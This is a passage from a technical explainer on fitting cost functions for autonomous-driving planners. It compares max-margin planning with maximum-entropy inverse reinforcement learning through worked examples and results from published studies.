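Ratliff and colleagues compare the difference between feature matching and MMP to that between generative and discriminative learning. A generative method models how the data arose. Feature matching does this by assuming that the expert acts nearly optimally in the same decision problem as the learner, and that some policy can reproduce the expert's averages. These assumptions allow its guarantee to hold for every possible set of weights. A discriminative method is trained only to produce the right output. MMP does not assume that the driver has a reward function, and it uses costs because they are a convenient way to make a planner produce the right path.

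*Learning to Search* criticizes the matching requirement more harshly, calling it both over-constrained and ill-posed. It calls the requirement over-constrained because, on real problems, an optimal policy almost never has exactly the demonstrated feature totals. The driver isn't acting in the planner's simplified world and is rarely optimal even in her own. The paper calls the requirement ill-posed because, once the learner may mix policies, infinitely many mixtures match the totals, and they can behave very differently. MMP instead returns one cost function and one deterministic plan.

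The criticism is fair for a planner that must drive in new places, but MMP gives up an advantage of feature matching, which protects whatever the driver cares about as long as the features capture it. MMP relies instead on the designer's definition of a mistake, the task loss. If the task loss measures distance from the demonstrated path, a plan half a metre to one side counts as nearly perfect, even when there is a cyclist in that half metre. The designer can fix this by giving collisions a large task loss, but she can only do so for dangers she has thought of.

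A single deterministic plan also poorly describes a driver whose behavior varies. Suppose a driver in identical situations overtakes the truck half the time and waits behind it the other half. Whatever its linear cost, an MMP planner will always overtake or always wait, unless the two plans have exactly equal costs. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning instead gives each plan a probability.

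## Fitting the cost of an on-road trajectory planner

Many on-road planners replace the grid with a candidate set, a finite list of trajectories that a car can follow, and choose the trajectory with the lowest cost. Max-margin fitting needs few changes to work with these planners. It penalises any candidate whose cost is too low, given how far it lies from the human's trajectory or how dangerous it is.

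Sadat, Ren and colleagues (2019) used this approach at Uber in *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles*. Their cost is a weighted sum of named features, so an engineer can read the fitted weights. As in the previous section, $w$ stands for the cost weights.

### From lanes to a list of trajectories

The planner starts with whichever of three manoeuvres traffic rules allow at that point: keeping the lane, changing left or changing right. Each manoeuvre has a path to follow, such as the centre line of the target lane, and the planner builds trajectories around it by combining two profiles. The speed profile sets how far along the path the car is at each moment. The planner generates many speed profiles by choosing different speeds for an intermediate time and for the end, then joining them with smooth polynomials. The sideways profile sets how far the car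 is from the path. It reaches some offset partway along and then returns to zero, which lets the car move a metre to the left to pass a parked van, for example. Combining 50 speed profiles with 40 sideways profiles would give 2,000 candidate trajectories for one manoeuvre.

Sadat and colleagues score each candidate trajectory on 30 features, called sub-costs, which cover collisions, safe distances, lane position, the route, the speed limit, comfort and distance travelled, which counts as a negative cost. Several features contain a small model of driving. For headway, the planner assumes that the car ahead brakes hard while its own car brakes comfortably, and measures how far the gap would fall short. For a pedestrian crossing or about to cross, it places a stop line across the lane and penalises any trajectory that passes the line. If it used the distance to the pedestrian instead, the car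 could lower its cost by steering round them. The engineer sets the safe distances and the comfortable braking rate as constants, and the fit doesn't change them.

Once the planner has picked the lowest-cost candidate, a second stage refines it with a standard optimiser, which adjusts the jerk and steering along the trajectory until it reaches a nearby minimum of the same cost function. Many earlier systems used a different cost function in each stage, so changing the first stage could disrupt the second.

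### Why picking the cheapest gives no gradient

Gradient descent is poorly suited to fitting the weights by minimising the distance between the trajectory that the planner chooses and the one that the human drove. The planner chooses from a list of candidates, and a slight change in a weight usually doesn't change its choice, so the distance stays the same and the gradient is zero.

In the scene with the slow truck, weights of 0 on delay and 0.4 on closeness make the planner wrongly stay behind, at a cost of 0.04 against 0.08 for overtaking wide. Raising the weight on delay to 0.01 changes the costs to 0.048 and 0.083, so the planner still stays behind. The gradient is therefore zero, even though enough weight on delay would correct the choice. The planner switches to overtaking only when that weight passes 0.08, where the distance jumps.

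The costs themselves do change smoothly with the weights, so the margin loss compares costs instead of choices. Writing $d_i$ for the human's trajectory in scene $i$, $\tau$ for a candidate and $L_i(\tau)$ for its task loss, Sadat and colleagues minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,w\cdot f(d_i) + \max_{\tau}\big(L_i(\tau) - w\cdot f(\tau)\big)\Big]$$

together with a penalty on large weights. This is the hinge loss of maximum margin planning, with the search over all plans cut down to a search over a list. Loss-augmented planning becomes trivial, because the computer can score the whole list and take the largest value. The task loss is the distance between the two trajectories' positions, plus fixed amounts if the candidate makes a different manoeuvre from the human or has an undesirable outcome.

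In maximum margin planning, the demonstration is one of the plans in the search, so the bracketed term can't fall below zero. A list of sampled trajectories will rarely include the human's exact trajectory, so the term can become negative. Fitting then continues to widen gaps that already meet their margins until the penalty on large weights stops it. Later planners avoid this by replacing negative values with zero.

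### The top-K violators and the multiplicative update

Instead of using only the worst violator in each scene, Sadat and colleagues average over the $K$ candidates with the highest values of $L_i(\tau) - w\cdot f(\tau)$:

$$g = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[f(d_i) - f(\tau_{i,k})\big].$$

Averaging reduces the effect of any one odd candidate on an update. But the formula averages over all $K$ candidates even if some of them don't violate their margins, so $K$ has to be small compared with the list. In the truck scene, $K=2$ would always include both alternatives, so every update would increase the weights on delay and closeness by the same amount, regardless of which margin the driver's trajectory failed to meet.

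The update multiplies each weight instead of adding to it:

$$w \leftarrow w\,e^{-\alpha g}.$$

An exponential is always positive, so a weight that starts positive stays positive. In the truck scene, with $\alpha = 1$, starting weights of $(1, 1)$ and updates that use only the worst violator, the weights on delay and closeness become $(0.82, 1.49)$, then $(0.67, 2.23)$, then $(1.11, 2.01)$. The last pair meets both margins, and neither weight had to be reset to zero, unlike with the additive update.

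The starting weights can't be zero, because the update multiplies each weight and would leave a zero weight at zero. The update also preserves each weight's sign, so the engineer chooses every sign in advance, and no recording can make the fitted cost function reward collisions. This is sensible for a product, but it means that a positive weight on collisions isn't evidence that drivers dislike them.

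The second stage's output changes smoothly with the weights, so Sadat and colleagues could train it directly on the squared distance from the human's positions, without such a substitute for a gradient. They call this distance the imitation loss and add it to the margin loss. To get its gradient, they run a few extra optimisation steps after the stage has found a solution and trace the effect of each weight back through those steps.

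### Thirty weights or nearly two thousand

Sadat and colleagues trained the planner on 12,000 recorded scenarios and tested it on another 1,600. The drivers had been instructed to drive smoothly and carefully and to obey all traffic rules. The researchers fitted three versions of the cost. The smallest has 30 weights, one per feature. The next has 90, with separate weights for keeping the lane, changing left and changing right. The largest has 1,890, because it also has separate weights for each of 21 time steps. This version can learn how much to discount the future, but it has 63 weights for each feature, so an engineer can't read a feature's importance from a single number.

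They measured the distance between the planned position and the human's after three seconds. On a separate set of 5,500 difficult scenarios, they also measured how often the plan overlapped with an obstacle within three seconds. The table shows what happened as they added the second-stage optimiser and then the imitation loss:

| Weights | Measure | Margin loss only | With optimiser | With optimiser and imitation loss |
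|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Distance | 2.100 m | 2.030 m | 1.992 m |
| 90 | Distance | 2.070 m | 2.000 m | 1.945 m |
| 1,890 | Distance | 1.750 m | 1.501 m | 1.495 m |
| 30 | Overlap | 1.390% | 1.020% | 1.010% |
| 90 | Overlap | 1.370% | 1.040% | 1.010% |
| 1,890 | Overlap | 1.130% | 0.936% | 0.826% |

The main baseline was a simpler planner that varies only the car's speed and has no second stage. Its distance from the human was 2.190 m, and it overlapped with obstacles in 3.23 per cent of scenarios, or about 178. The largest version was 0.695 m closer to the human and overlapped with obstacles in about 45 scenarios.

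Of the 0.695 m reduction, the optimiser accounts for 0.249 m and the imitation loss for 0.006 m. The remaining 0.440 m, obtained with the margin loss alone, measures the benefit of better candidates and more weights. Most of it comes from the weights, since going from 30 to 1,890 lowers the distance from 2.100 m to 1.750 m before the optimiser runs. The 0.440 m doesn't measure what the margin loss contributes, because Sadat and colleagues fitted the baseline's weights with a margin loss too.

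The imitation loss seems to help more with overlap, which falls from 0.936 to 0.826 per cent in the largest version. That drop is about six scenarios out of 5,500, and in the smallest version the difference is less than one scenario. The optimiser's effect on overlap is more convincing because it appears in all three versions.

The paper presents the method as a replacement for tuning weights by hand, but none of its comparisons includes a hand-tuned version of the same cost. The results show that a margin loss can fit nearly 2,000 weights, too many to tune by hand, but not that it fits 30 weights better than an experienced engineer would.

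Even when the planner's positions matched the human drivers' more closely, its driving style still differed from theirs. The largest version had less jerk than the human drivers (0.143 against 0.237) but more sideways acceleration (0.279 against 0.168), and it exceeded the speed limit by twice as much on average (0.28 against 0.14 km/h). All the tests were open-loop, so the planner never had to continue from a position that its own plan had led to.

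### A cost without a feature list

*End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner from the same Uber group, first presented in 2019, that uses the margin loss to train a neural network. The network takes in laser scans and a map and produces a stack of grids, one for each half-second of the next three seconds. Each cell holds the cost of being in that place at that time, and the cost of a trajectory is the sum of the costs in the cells it passes through. This cost function has no weights on named features that a person could inspect.

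The margin loss makes it possible to train the network without labelling the correct cost of each patch of road, which nobody can do. The network only needs to give the human's trajectory a lower cost than sampled alternatives. The sampler draws straight lines, circular arcs and clothoids (curves that a car follows when the driver turns the wheel at a steady rate), with accelerations between −5 and 5 metres per second squared. During training, 80 per cent of the alternatives do not match the car's current state, for instance because they start at the wrong speed, which gives the network some easy cases to begin with.

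On 1,000 test scenarios, 0.78 per cent of the trajectories planned with the learned cost collided with another vehicle within three seconds. A network trained to predict the human's positions directly had a collision rate of 1.72 per cent, even though it stayed closer to the human's trajectory (1.92 m against 2.35 m). A manual cost had the highest rate, 2.21 per cent, but it was crude, assigning 0 to roads, 255 to detected objects and 100 to everything else.

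Dropping the feature list also limits what the cost can express. Jerk depends on several successive positions, so a cost that sums separate cells can't penalise it. When the Uber group later tested both planners on the same data, the planner with the neural cost produced nearly three times as much jerk as the one with the 2019 weighted sum (4.36 against 1.52). This fits the explanation, but the two planners also generated their candidate trajectories differently.

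### Margins for danger

A margin based on distance alone hardly separates the human's trajectory from a nearby one that hits a cyclist. Researchers who train such planners therefore add a penalty for danger to the margin. In the loss that Zeng and colleagues use, a candidate trajectory must cost more than the human's by at least the distance between the two, plus a constant for every time step where the candidate hits something or breaks a traffic rule.

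Khurana, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Raycasting for Self-supervised Occupancy Forecasting*, tested a version of this penalty that needs no labelled objects. Space that a laser beam has passed through must be empty, so they penalised candidates that left the space that later scans showed to be free. Both groups also trained the same planner with a margin based on distance alone. The figures are for three seconds ahead:

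| Test | Collisions, distance margin only | Collisions, with penalty | Distance from human, without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, Uber recordings | 1.40% | 0.78% | not reported |
| Khurana and colleagues, nuScenes dataset | 1.95% | 1.07% | 2.47 m, 2.54 m |
| Khurana and colleagues, ONCE dataset | 2.47% | 1.84% | 3.33 m, 4.15 m |

The penalty reduced collisions by between a quarter and a half, and where the researchers measured distance, the planner moved further from the human. Both changes came from the designer's penalty, because the recordings were the same with and without it. A large part of these planners' safety therefore did not come from fitting the cost to human driving.

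Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020), in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*, went further and gave danger a margin of its own. Their planner, P3, predicts how likely each patch of road is to be occupied over the next five seconds. The collision cost $c_o^t$ depends on the occupancy under the car at step $t$, and $c_r$ is the rest of the cost. For each scene, the loss is the largest value over the candidates of

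$$\Big[\,c_r(d) - c_r(\tau) + L_{\text{im}} + \sum_t \big[\,c_o^t(d) - c_o^t(\tau) + L_{\text{safe}}^t\,\big]_+\Big]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The imitation margin $L_{\text{im}}$ is the distance from the human's trajectory, and the safety margin $L_{\text{safe}}^t$ depends on whether the candidate hits something at step $t$ and how severely.

Suppose a candidate has an imitation margin of 2 and hits a parked car at one step, with a safety margin of 5. If its collision cost is 10 higher than the human's and their other costs are equal, it would meet a single combined margin of 7. In P3's loss, the inner bracket becomes zero, but the imitation margin of 2 remains. The other features still have to raise the candidate's cost above the human's, so a huge collision weight can't explain why the human took a different path.

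The protection works in only one direction. If the other features add 10 to the same candidate's cost and the collision cost adds nothing, the total is $-10 + 2 + 5 = -3$ and the loss is zero, so the crash counts as adequately penalised. Those features might not penalise a crash in another scene, where it happens in the middle of the lane at a comfortable speed. To make the collision cost sufficient by itself, an engineer would have to move the inner bracket outside the outer one, as a separate loss.

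In open-loop tests, 1.78 per cent of P3's plans led to a collision within five seconds, compared with 2.94 per cent for the 2019 planner and 5.22 per cent for the neural cost. This is weak evidence for the separate margins, because Sadat and colleagues didn't test P3 without the safety margin. They did vary how the system represents other road users and whether it trains perception and planning together, and both affected the results.

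### Which scenes to fit on

*QuAD* (Biswas, Casas and colleagues, 2024), from the self-driving company Waabi, applies P3's two-margin loss to highway driving. The planner generates candidate trajectories first and then predicts occupancy only on or near those trajectories, which saves computation. The engineers train the occupancy model, freeze it, and then fit the cost weights on a few features such as comfort, lane position, progress and collision probability.

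The demonstrations came from another planner, the "expert", which had hand-tuned costs and could see the true positions and current plans of all the simulated cars around it. The fitted weights therefore describe that planner's choices rather than those of human drivers.

In about 200 difficult simulated scenarios, QuAD crashed in 2.1 per cent, a version of P3 crashed in 6.8 per cent, and the expert never crashed. QuAD reached its goal without a crash or traffic violation in 84.7 per cent of scenarios, compared with 76.3 per cent for P3 and 91.6 per cent for the expert. Since QuAD and P3 both fit a weighted sum with a margin loss, the gap between them is mainly due to their different occupancy models.

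A more useful result for fitting weights comes from changing the scenes. Biswas and colleagues fitted the weights on difficult scenarios, such as cars cutting in and blocked lanes, on ordinary highway driving, or on an equal mix:

| Scenes used to fit the weights | Crashes in difficult scenarios | Crashes in ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult only | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Half and half | 8.9% | 2.2% |
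| Ordinary only | 36.3% | 21.4% |

Weights fitted on difficult scenes worked better in difficult scenes, as expected, but they also worked much better in ordinary driving than weights fitted on ordinary driving. This is probably because ordinary driving, like the traffic recordings discussed earlier, hardly shows how much the expert would give up to avoid a crash, so comfort and lane position alone can account for the expert's choices. Consistent with this, the planner fitted on ordinary driving was smoother, with half the jerk of the one fitted on difficult scenes.

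A separate test suggests that badly fitted weights can cause more crashes than leaving out the collision cost. Removing that cost from QuAD raised crashes in the difficult scenarios by only 5.3 percentage points, to about 7 per cent, presumably because other features still kept the car away from its neighbours. The full set of features, with weights fitted on ordinary driving, led to five times as many crashes.

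This is awkward for an engineer with recordings of human drivers, because most human driving is ordinary. She can select the scenes where drivers had to brake, yield or squeeze through, but the fitted weights will then depend on her selection as well as on the drivers.

### What the list leaves out

The candidates matter as much as the scenes, because a margin loss can only compare the human with trajectories on the list. Suppose that, in the truck scene, the sampler never generates "stay behind". The only remaining requirement is that cutting in costs at least 0.5 more than overtaking wide:

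$$-0.2\,w_{\text{delay}} + 0.4\,w_{\text{closeness}} \ge 0.5.$$

The smallest non-negative weights that satisfy it are $(0, 1.25)$, compared with about $(0.72, 1.61)$ for the full list, so delay now has zero weight. The fit looks perfect because the driver's choice beats every listed alternative by its full margin. But if the planner on the car can stay behind the truck, it would do so indefinitely, because staying behind has a cost of 0.125 and overtaking wide has a cost of 0.25. Without the limit to non-negative weights, the smallest weights would be $(-0.5, 1.0)$, which is even worse because the planner would treat delay as a benefit.

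The driver accepted a little closeness to avoid a long delay, but only the comparison with staying behind showed this. In the remaining comparison, she accepted some delay to avoid closeness, so the fitted cost penalizes only closeness, even though nothing about the driver has changed.

The multiplicative update can make the problem hard to notice. From starting weights of $(1, 1)$, it meets the one remaining margin at $(0.67, 2.23)$, where the planner would still overtake. From $(0.1, 1)$, it stops at $(0.08, 1.49)$, where the planner would wait. Both times, the weight on delay comes from the engineer's starting guess, so refitting from several starting points is a quick way to find weights that the data don't support.

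Every sampler leaves out some kinds of trajectory, though a real one is unlikely to leave out those that stay in the lane. In the 2019 Uber planner, every sideways profile has to end on the centre of the path. If a driver ends a recording half a metre off-centre beside a row of parked cars, no candidate does the same. Her distance from the centre is then larger than that of the candidates she is compared with, so each update lowers the weight on keeping to the centre. Similarly, if the engineer compares unsmoothed recordings with these smooth candidates, the fitted weight on jerk will tend to be too low.

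Khurana and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they moved from nuScenes to ONCE, which covers a wider range of roads. Lines, circles and clothoids no longer captured the speeds and directions of the human drivers, so the team added 200 recorded trajectories, chosen to match the car's current speed and direction, to the 2,000 from the standard sampler.

In *GAD*, Sun, Jia and colleagues (2024) compared several sources of candidate trajectories at the carmaker Jidu Auto. They fitted a neural cost function to 10 hours of human driving with a margin loss, and also tried it on a test car. In open-loop tests with candidates from geometric curves and retrieved recordings, the planned position after three seconds was 2.15 m from the human driver's, and the collision rate was 0.48 per cent. With candidates from a lane-based sampler and a network that imitates drivers, the distance fell to 1.84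 m but the collision rate rose to 1.07 per cent. The choice of candidates therefore affected collisions about as much as the danger penalty did in the earlier tests.

They also trained a network to generate candidate trajectories that score low under the current cost function. The margin loss then raises the cost of any candidate that scores too low for how dangerous it is or how far it strays from the human trajectory. This partly restores the ability of maximum margin planning on a grid to search every possible path for the worst violation. The search is still incomplete because the generator is also trained to stay close to what human drivers did, so it is least likely to propose trajectories far from any in the recordings.

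## Choosing another objective when drivers are inconsistent

Suppose two drivers approach the same slow truck at the same speed and in the same traffic. One overtakes wide and the other stays behind. With a task loss of 0.2 for either mismatch, a margin method can fit the first driver only with weights that make the cost of overtaking at least 0.2 lower than the cost of waiting. To fit the second, the cost of overtaking must be at least 0.2 higher. No weights can do both, and recording more drivers doesn't help. A new feature would help only if it distinguished the two situations, for instance by recording that the second driver was about to leave the motorway.

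### What slack repairs

The slack variables in maximum margin planning (MMP) guarantee that the program has a solution even when the drivers' demonstrations conflict, but the resulting cost function may describe the drivers poorly.

Let $g$ be the cost of waiting minus the cost of overtaking, and suppose that 80 per cent of drivers overtake and 20 per cent wait. While $g$ is between −0.2 and 0.2, the average violation is

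$$0.8\,(0.2 - g) + 0.2\,(0.2 + g) = 0.2 - 0.6\,g.$$

The average violation falls until $g$ reaches 0.2, where the overtaking drivers have their full margin. Beyond that, only the waiting drivers' violation remains, and it grows with $g$. The fitted $g$ is therefore 0.2 if the penalty on large weights is small. If only 51 per cent of drivers overtake, the average violation is $0.2 - 0.02\,g$, and the fitted $g$ is still 0.2. The fitted gap equals the designer's task loss whether the drivers were almost evenly split or unanimous.

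In a single scene like this, slack works as a majority vote. This handles lapses, such as a distracted driver who stays behind the truck, but it fails when no plan has a majority. Suppose 40 per cent of drivers overtake wide, 30 per cent wait and 30 per cent cut in, with a task loss of 0.2 for every mismatch. Giving the wide overtake a lower cost than the other two plans reduces the violation for 40 per cent of drivers and increases it by the same amount for the other 60 per cent. The average violation is lowest when all three plans have the same cost, and the smallest weights that achieve this are zero, which produces the zero reward that the margin was meant to rule out.

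### A probability for every trajectory

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected that MMP has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and significantly better than every alternative. They expected this to happen often, because people act imperfectly and a planner captures only part of what they react to. J. Andrew Bagnell, who co-wrote this paper, had also co-written the one on MMP. *Driving with Style* (2019) repeats the point about imperfect demonstrations, and says that most research on inverse reinforcement learning over the previous decade focused on maximum entropy.

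Ziebart and colleagues also criticised feature matching because many mixtures of policies can match an imperfect expert, and it gives no rule for choosing among them. They choose the probability distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy, $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$, among those that match the expert's feature totals. Entropy is higher when the probability is spread more evenly, so this distribution adds no preference among trajectories beyond what matching the features requires.

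The standard method of Lagrange multipliers finds it. With a multiplier $w$ for the feature totals and $\nu$ for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, the condition for each trajectory is

$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 - w\cdot f(\tau) - \nu = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad P(\tau) = \frac{e^{-w\cdot f(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{-w\cdot f(\tau')}}.$$

The multipliers $w$ are the cost weights. Trajectories with equal costs are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7.

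To fit the weights, maximise the probability of the demonstrations. The loss for scene $i$ is

$$-\log P(d_i) = w\cdot f(d_i) + \log\sum_\tau e^{-w\cdot f(\tau)}.$$

Differentiating the logarithm gives $-\sum_\tau f(\tau)\,e^{-w\cdot f(\tau)}$ divided by the same sum without $f(\tau)$, which is $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)f(\tau)$. The gradient is therefore the demonstrated features minus the expected features. Leaving out the penalty on large weights, the two update rules are:

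$$\text{maximum entropy:}\quad f(d_i) - \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,f(\tau) \qquad\qquad \text{MMP:}\quad f(d_i) - f(p_i^*)$$

Maximum entropy subtracts the average features of all the alternatives, weighted by their probability, whereas MMP subtracts only the features of the worst violator $p_i^*$. Maximum entropy also omits the task loss, because that term was there to set the margins.

The maximum-entropy gradient is zero when the expected features equal the demonstrated ones. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies to a single stochastic policy instead of a mixture of policies.

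In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) multiply the exponent by a factor $\beta$, which describes how close the drivers are to perfect optimisers. Doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every weight, so they set it to 1. Therefore, the larger the maximum-entropy weights are overall, the more often the drivers chose the lowest-cost option.

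### Eighty per cent overtake

With two plans, the ratio of the probabilities is $e^g$. If 80 per cent of drivers overtake, this ratio has to be 4, so $g = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Unlike the MMP gap, it changes with the drivers' behaviour:

| Drivers who overtake | Fitted gap, MMP | Fitted gap, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 1.39 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 4.60 |
| 100% | 0.2 | grows without limit |

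The last row describes a practical problem. If every driver makes the same choice, the maximum entropy likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow, so the engineer has to add a penalty on large weights. MMP stops increasing the weights once it meets the margins. Maximum entropy does better in the three-way split where MMP failed. It returns weights of 0.80 on delay and 1.12 on closeness, which give overtaking wide the lowest cost and a probability of 40 per cent.

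A planner that always picks the cheapest plan will overtake with either gap, so in this one scene the choice of method makes no difference to the car. It starts to matter when several scenes have to share the same weights. In the truck scene, overtaking saves 0.5 of delay and adds 0.1 of closeness. Suppose that in a tighter scene it saves 0.2 and adds 0.2, and 60 per cent of drivers wait. With two scenes and two weights, each method can reach its preferred gap in both:

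| Method | Gap in truck scene | Gap in tighter scene | Weight on delay | Weight on closeness | Closeness ÷ delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMP | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.33 |
| Maximum entropy | 1.39 | −0.41 | 3.97 | 6.00 | 1.51 |

In a third scene, overtaking saves 0.4 of delay and adds 0.2 of closeness. With the MMP weights, overtaking costs 0.05 more than waiting, so the car waits. With the maximum-entropy weights, it costs 0.39 less, so the car overtakes, and the model predicts that 60 per cent of drivers would do the same. The two methods disagree because MMP treats majorities of 80 per cent and 60 per cent as equally strong evidence, while maximum entropy infers a larger difference in cost from the larger majority. Maximum entropy makes better use of the data if the probability that drivers make a choice falls exponentially with its cost.

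### Crowded candidate lists

On a road network or a grid, the sum over trajectories can have too many terms for a computer to list. Ziebart and colleagues calculate it by working backwards from the destination, much as a planner does. An on-road planner can instead sum over its candidate trajectories, as Huang and colleagues did. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) takes the same approach.

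This makes the fit sensitive to how many candidates of each kind the sampler produces. Suppose the list contains nine nearly identical overtaking trajectories and one trajectory that waits. At equal costs, the model gives overtaking a probability of 90 per cent. To bring that down to the observed 80 per cent, the fit has to make the cost of overtaking $\ln(9/4) \approx 0.81$ higher than the cost of waiting. A planner that picks the lowest-cost candidate would then always wait, although four out of five drivers overtook. MMP doesn't have this problem, because adding copies of the worst violator doesn't change its loss.

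Wu and colleagues deal with uneven lists by dividing the space of feature values into bins and resampling so that each bin holds about the same number of trajectories. On recordings of cars crossing a roundabout freely, resampling reduced the average distance between predicted and actual trajectories from 0.26 m to 0.21 m. For cars merging into a roundabout, it raised the probability of the recorded trajectories but left the distance about the same (0.067 m without resampling and 0.072 m with it).

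The formula for $P(\tau)$ is exact when each action has a predictable result. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues assume that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting derivation heuristic and replace it. They also found that existing implementations compute the expected features only approximately, and that an exact algorithm recovered better rewards in their experiments. A planner that scores its candidates against one fixed traffic forecast avoids the problem of random outcomes, but only by treating the forecast as certain.

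### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on taxi drivers' route choices. They collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and matched them to a map of over 300,000 road segments. After removing short, circular and noisy trips, they used a fifth of the rest for training and kept 7,403 trips for testing. They described each route with 22 features, which were the miles on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind.

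Each method received the start and end of a test trip and predicted the route:

| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% of the distance matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| MMP | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Turn-by-turn probabilities | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Maximum entropy matched about 475 more trips than MMP at the 90 per cent level. Each method in the table predicted only one route per trip, so the advantage comes from better weights, not several guesses. The features left out the time of day and the weather, so the same trip could easily follow different routes on different days, which is the kind of inconsistency Ziebart and colleagues meant.

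The turn-by-turn model is an older probabilistic method that gives each turn a probability based on the best route after it. This can distort preferences. If two of three equally good routes begin with the same turn, the model gives those two 25 per cent each and the third 50 per cent, whereas maximum entropy gives all three equal probability. The turn-by-turn model's improvement over MMP in shared distance was still about 70 per cent as large as maximum entropy's. Most of the benefit in this test therefore seems to come from using probabilities rather than from the particular formula.

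Ziebart and colleagues don't report which task loss they gave MMP, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. They also didn't vary how inconsistent the data was, so the experiment doesn't directly show that inconsistency caused the gap.

### Driving styles and individual drivers

In *Learning driving styles for autonomous vehicles from demonstration* (2015), Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard applied maximum entropy to the motion of the car itself to learn the styles of individual drivers. A car can follow infinitely many smooth trajectories, which makes the expected features hard to compute. Kuderer and colleagues instead used the features of the best trajectory under the current weights, as Huang and colleagues describe.

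Subtracting the features of only the single best trajectory changes the method more than it appears to, because the result is the maximum margin planning (MMP) update with the task loss set to zero. Suppose the only options are overtaking and waiting, and 80 per cent of drivers overtake. The update lowers the cost of waiting relative to overtaking whenever overtaking has the lower cost, and raises it whenever waiting does, so the two costs end up nearly equal. The shortcut works better when behaviour varies by degree. If a driver brakes a little harder on some days than on others, the best trajectory can shift smoothly until its braking equals her average.

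Wu and colleagues compared the shortcut with an average over sampled trajectories, using recordings from roundabouts. They trained on 80 trajectories of cars driving freely and 150 pairs of cars in merging traffic, and tested on 33 and 83 others. They also tried the fitted weights at merges with a different road layout. The figures are average distances from the human's trajectory:

| Test | Single best trajectory | Average over samples |
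|---|---|---|
| Free driving, same roundabout | 0.29 m | 0.21 m |
| Free driving, new location | 0.89 m | 0.74 m |
| Merging, same roundabout | 0.14 m | 0.066 m |
| Merging, new location | 0.17 m | 0.072 m |

The averaging method also trained much faster, because it generates its samples once, whereas the shortcut has to find a new best trajectory in every round. For free driving, training took 6 minutes instead of 30 hours. The test sets are small, and the comparison doesn't include a margin method, since the shortcut has no task loss. But the results suggest that averaging over alternatives, which separates maximum entropy from MMP's update, is useful.

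Wu and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all drivers and describe the result as an average over them. Some of the inconsistency in such data may come from differences between drivers. In a highway study, Huang and colleagues fitted separate maximum-entropy weights for 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes, and compared them with one shared set fitted to 20 vehicles. After five seconds, the predicted position was on average 2.07 m from the driver's real position with that driver's own weights and 2.68 m with the shared weights. Standard formulas for car following and lane changing were off by 4.50 m. The measure is lenient because it counts only the closest of the model's three most likely trajectories.

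Separate weights removed nearly a quarter of the error, though the overlapping clips discussed earlier probably exaggerate the improvement. On the training clips, separate weights gave the driver's actual trajectory a typical probability of about 13 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the shared weights and about 3 per cent for a random choice among 30 candidates. Much of the drivers' behaviour remains unexplained, but not all of this is due to inconsistency, because candidates whose final speeds differ by only 1 metre per second split the probability between them.

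In those tests, the model was given the actual movements of the surrounding cars. When Huang and colleagues used forecasts instead, as a real car would have to, the error rose by 0.25 m with separate weights and 0.04 m with shared ones. Separate weights still gave a lower error, 2.32 m against 2.72 m, but by a smaller margin.

### Routes in Google Maps

The largest comparison of the two objectives is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), which introduces receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP). RHIP treats a driver as choosing probabilistically over the next $H$ road segments and then following the lowest-cost route to the destination. It reduces to maximum entropy when $H$ is infinite and to the turn-by-turn model when $H$ is 1. When $H$ is 0, the driver's choices are no longer random and the gradient becomes the demonstrated route minus the single lowest-cost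 route, which is the MMP update if the margin is first added to the reward.

The Google researchers took their routes from people using the app's navigation and compared the methods in nine metropolitan areas, with about 360,000 test routes. The table shows how often the planned route matched the driven one exactly:

| Cost function | MMP | Maximum entropy | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 42.4% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
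| Neural network | 42.4% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Separate term for every road segment | 48.5% | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| Network plus separate terms | 46.8% | 50.1% | 50.3% |

The fastest route matched the driver's route 40.3 per cent of the time, and adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.7 per cent. All the fits started from the hand-tuned version, so MMP with a weighted sum ended up matching slightly fewer routes than it did at the start. Maximum entropy did better than MMP with every cost function.

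The choice of objective often mattered less than the choice of cost function. Giving every road segment its own term raised MMP by 6.1 percentage points and narrowed maximum entropy's lead from 2.8 points to 0.7. These terms can correct errors that the features can't express. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, and the road's own term offset the marking. MMP caught up most when the model could make up for what the features missed, which agrees with Ziebart and colleagues' claim that margin methods do worse when the planner misses part of what drivers react to. But the network with separate terms could also make up for these gaps, and MMP still lagged by 3.3 points with it, so this can't be the whole explanation.

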